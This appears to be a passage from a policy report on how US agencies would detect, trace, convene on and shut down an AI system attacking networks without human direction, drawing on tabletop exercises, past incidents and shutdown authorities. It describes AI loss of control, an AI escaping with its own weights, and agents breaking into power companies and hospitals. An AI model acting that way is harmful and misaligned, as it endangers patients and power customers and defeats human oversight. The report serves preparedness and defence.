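Neither series makes it easy to tell whether responders are getting faster. CISA's exercises cover a different subject each time (internet infrastructure in 2020, industrial controls in 2022 and cloud services in 2024), and its latest report does not give the time each federal step took. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cyber teams by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, recommends testing the same skills in comparable exercises and recording both speed and accuracy. National exercises would benefit from this too.

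### Exercises in which AI is the problem

CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024 with companies and foreign partners. The exercises aimed to improve information sharing and response plans for "cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system", according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. The lessons were to go into a playbook, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*. CISA published a playbook in January 2025 that mainly explains how to voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. The playbook is less useful when the AI system is the attacker, because the system's developer may not know there is anything to share.

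In 2025, the research organization RAND tested a scenario much closer to an autonomous AI incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the scenario, called Robot Insurgency. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security.

The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when officials had confirmed that AI agents were acting on their own and had spread around the world.

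In every run, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If the cause was an AI system outside anyone's control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They did not think they could do both. They identified a few steps worth taking before officials knew the cause, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might control.

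All four groups wanted to shut down affected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They also wanted a way to strike back at the AI system. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which shows how little existing planning they could draw on. Players in one run pointed out that they might not even be able to trust the phone network.

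The exercise was better at finding missing plans than at predicting what would happen. Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts the rest. RAND told the players the cause after a week, so they never had to identify it themselves. The scenario also had the AI agents already spread worldwide, which partly explains the players' pessimism. RAND has since broadened the series, and Girven, who works on it, counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios.

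The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another exercise that began earlier in a crisis, with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. This is probably more realistic, since officials would rarely start with a confirmed cause. Staff at the same institute later studied the warning signs that might come before a loss of control (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026).

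Most published research on losing control of an AI system is about preventing it. Gruetzemacher (2026) found that very little covers what to do afterward, and proposed a framework for containing the system, neutralizing it and making society better able to withstand the damage. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to urgent threats from AI, and loss of control was one of its three scenarios.

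### A scenario on paper

Suppose an AI system begins breaking into networks without any person directing it. It has used stolen accounts to rent computers in Virginia, the Netherlands and Japan. Within a day it has broken into two American power companies and a hospital chain. Its purpose is unclear, but it could disable equipment that patients or power customers depend on.

To prevent serious harm, responders working through the full federal process have to satisfy this condition:

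**detection + recognition + convening + authorization + containment < time to serious harm**

Recognition means working out that an AI system is choosing the attack's steps, and whose system it is. The time to serious harm is measured from the first break-in. The sum excludes recovery because recovery mostly determines how long the harm lasts. It is also calculated as if each stage starts when the last one ends, though some could overlap.

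Nobody has recorded all five times in one incident, but earlier cases supply a figure for each.

| Step | Recorded time | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 15 hours | Shinhan Bank, the fastest of three South Korean banks in 2026 |
| Recognition | 7 days | Hugging Face, from cutting off the agents to learning whose they were |
| Convening | 3 days | SolarWinds, from CISA's directive to the coordination group |
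| Authorization | 9 days | Exchange, from the scan for hackers' files to the FBI's warrant |
| Containment | 5½ hours | OpenAI, from the July 19 alert to the first shutdowns |
| **Total** | **About 20 days** | |

In the fastest intrusions of 2026, attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. Convening alone took 24 times as long in the SolarWinds case, and the total time is about 160 times as long.

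A real incident might be less demanding than this comparison suggests. Privileged access is not yet serious harm, and OpenAI's agents had free access to Hugging Face's systems for two days without breaking anything important. Officials in the SolarWinds and Exchange cases also had no reason to finish within hours. But the detection figure alone is five times the three hours, and changing how federal officials convene meetings would not shorten it.

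What counts as serious harm also matters. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. The system in this scenario might take weeks to do that much harm, so responders would have a better chance of preventing a catastrophe than of saving the first hospital's records.

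### Who would do what

**Detection** would fall to the power companies and the hospital chain. No federal agency watches private networks or the rented computers. The cloud providers might notice a stolen account or unusual traffic.

**Recognition** would involve the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each might hold part of the evidence, but none has the specific job of deciding whether an AI system is acting alone. The activity might look like the work of a person using ARTEX. The Commerce Department's center for AI standards has model testers who could help, but PPD-41 gives it no role.

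The developer might be the first to recognize its own system, if someone asked. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. But these deadlines only help once the developer knows what has happened.

The White House is responsible for **convening** the response. The Cyber Response Group or two of its member agencies could start a Cyber UCG, the Secretary of Homeland Security could declare a significant incident, and the president's AI task force might want its own meeting with the developer. Because these options overlap, one official's absence could not block a response, but the developer might have to join three separate calls.

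CISA wrote internal guidance in November 2026 on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). The guidance could speed up the briefings, but CISA has no power to make the other agencies decide faster.

**Containment** would depend on where the model runs. If the system uses a model on the developer's own servers, the developer could cut it off everywhere at once. If it has its own copy of the model, the cloud providers would have to shut down every rented machine it was running on, ideally at the same moment, so that it could not move between them. A thief or an escaped system that has a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model beyond the developer's reach. This is one reason to protect the weights, and *Strengthening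 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help secure them.

Foreign partners would have trouble knowing whom to call about a joint shutdown. In Cyber Storm IX, players were unsure which office inside CISA should speak to other governments.

**Recovery** would be the victims' responsibility, with help from CISA, private response firms and the energy and health agencies. Those agencies could find substitute power or hospital beds, but in Cyber Storm IX most sector agencies lacked the knowledge or staff to help with technical work. PPD-41 also does not specify who would decide that the AI system was gone, and a victim that reconnected too early could let a surviving copy back in.

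### Who can order a shutdown?

The developer and the cloud providers could suspend the accounts without being ordered to. If one refused, or wanted legal protection before cutting off a paying customer, officials would have few options.

| Who | What they can order | Main limit in this scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA | Federal civilian agencies to disconnect a system | Cannot order developers or cloud providers |
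| NSA | Action on national security systems, including those that contractors run | Does not cover ordinary commercial systems |
| Federal judge, at the Justice Department's request | Seizure of a server, or in some cases an injunction | Takes time, and generally depends on a crime |
| Energy Secretary, after the president declares a grid emergency | Power companies to take emergency measures | Does not reach the AI system's own computers |
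| President, in a war or threat of war | Closure or control of communications networks | May not cover data centers or an accident |

The Justice Department has used injunctions against botnets since 2011, so a judge could probably act against rented servers in Virginia if prosecutors could identify a crime. Identifying one is easier if a person stole the accounts than if software did. No federal official appears to have a clear power to order a developer to switch off a model quickly without going to court, though the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create one.

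American orders would have even less force in the Netherlands and Japan. Many countries, including all three in this scenario, belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, under which each member has a contact available around the clock. These contacts can quickly get evidence preserved, but shutting down a server depends on local law. Japan's new law will let designated police do it. If the rented machines belong to an American cloud company, though, calling its headquarters might be a faster way to reach the machines in all three countries than using any treaty.

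### The case that the system would cope

The power companies and the hospital chain could each disconnect their own systems as soon as they noticed the intruder, without waiting for the federal government. Colonial Pipeline did so about an hour after an employee found the ransom note. For them, the sum includes only the time for detection and containment.

Vendors could protect many more organizations, as Microsoft did within three hours in Ukraine. A developer that found its own model responsible would probably stop it, if only to limit its legal liability. The system's need for powerful computers would also limit where it could hide. Overlap between agencies could help too, because CISA, the NSA or a foreign partner might find a clue that the FBI missed.

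This argument is a good one when an incident affects a few well-staffed organizations. The government could take days to convene and still be useful, because its main jobs would be to warn others and help with recovery.

### The case that it would not

Local containment protects one network at a time. While the hospital chain disconnects its servers, the AI system could be breaking into other networks from the same rented computers. OpenAI's agents kept running for six days after Hugging Face shut them out.

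Overlapping agencies also need to share what they know if they are to back each other up. The FBI reportedly knew about the Hugging Face attack early, for example, but that does not seem to have led anyone to OpenAI. If one agency holds the victim's logs and another knows which developer's customers behave the way those logs show, having both pieces of information doesn't help until someone compares them.

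An AI system that attacked hundreds of small utilities and hospitals at once would make this worse, because these organizations are the least able to disconnect safely or run by hand. They would also compete for help from private response firms, which were already turning victims away in October 2026.

The case that responders could cope is therefore strongest for containing the system on a single network, and weakest for finding its source and stopping it in several countries. Real incidents have provided better evidence on containment than any exercise has, but responders have almost no experience of tracing and stopping such a system across borders.

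### Should officials have authority in advance?

RAND's players wanted a shutdown plan and rules for dealing with a hostile AI system in place before a crisis began. The law that created the National Cyber Director also calls for plans that delegate authority in advance. There are several ways to delegate it, with different risks.

The simplest option is an agreement in which a cloud provider or developer promises to suspend an account within an hour if an FBI or CISA duty officer supplies specific evidence, such as logs showing an attack in progress. This would need no new law, and the company could check the evidence against its own records. The agreement would not bind companies that refused to sign, including many foreign ones.

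Congress could instead let an official issue short-term emergency orders. The Energy Secretary's power over the grid is a model, because orders under it expire after 15 days unless the secretary renews them. But it covers malicious cyberattacks, and damage an AI system caused while pursuing another task might not count as one. A law for AI incidents should apply based on the danger, regardless of anyone's intent. It should also require a judge to review the order within a day or two and let customers recover their losses if officials were wrong.

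The fastest option is an automatic shutdown, similar to the way stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes after the main index falls 7%. But an AI attack is harder to detect than a falling index because it can look like legitimate security testing. An automatic rule could cut off hospitals that use the same data center, and an attacker could fake the warning signs to cause that. For now, automatic pauses make more sense inside a developer's own tests, where a mistake would do little harm.

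RAND's players raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into many products. Those concerns apply less to an order against one account than to a switch that could disable thousands of machines, because a mistaken official or a hacker could do more damage with the switch.

Advance authority would also solve only part of the timing problem. If it eliminated the time spent on convening and authorization, the 20 days in the table would fall to about eight, and seven of those went to finding out whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. A power to stop an AI system wouldn't do much good unless officials could trace the system quickly. AI developers could help by agreeing in advance to check their logs within hours of an official request.

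Utilities and hospitals can also delay serious harm by separating critical equipment from office networks, requiring a second identity check at login, and practicing how to work by hand. RAND's players asked for backup systems for the same reason. These measures help against both human and AI attackers, and they don't depend on a fast government decision.

CISA could test much of this cheaply in a future Cyber Storm exercise. It could call an AI developer and two cloud providers without warning on a weekend, give them the details of a fictional attacking account, and time how long each takes to find someone with the authority to suspend it.
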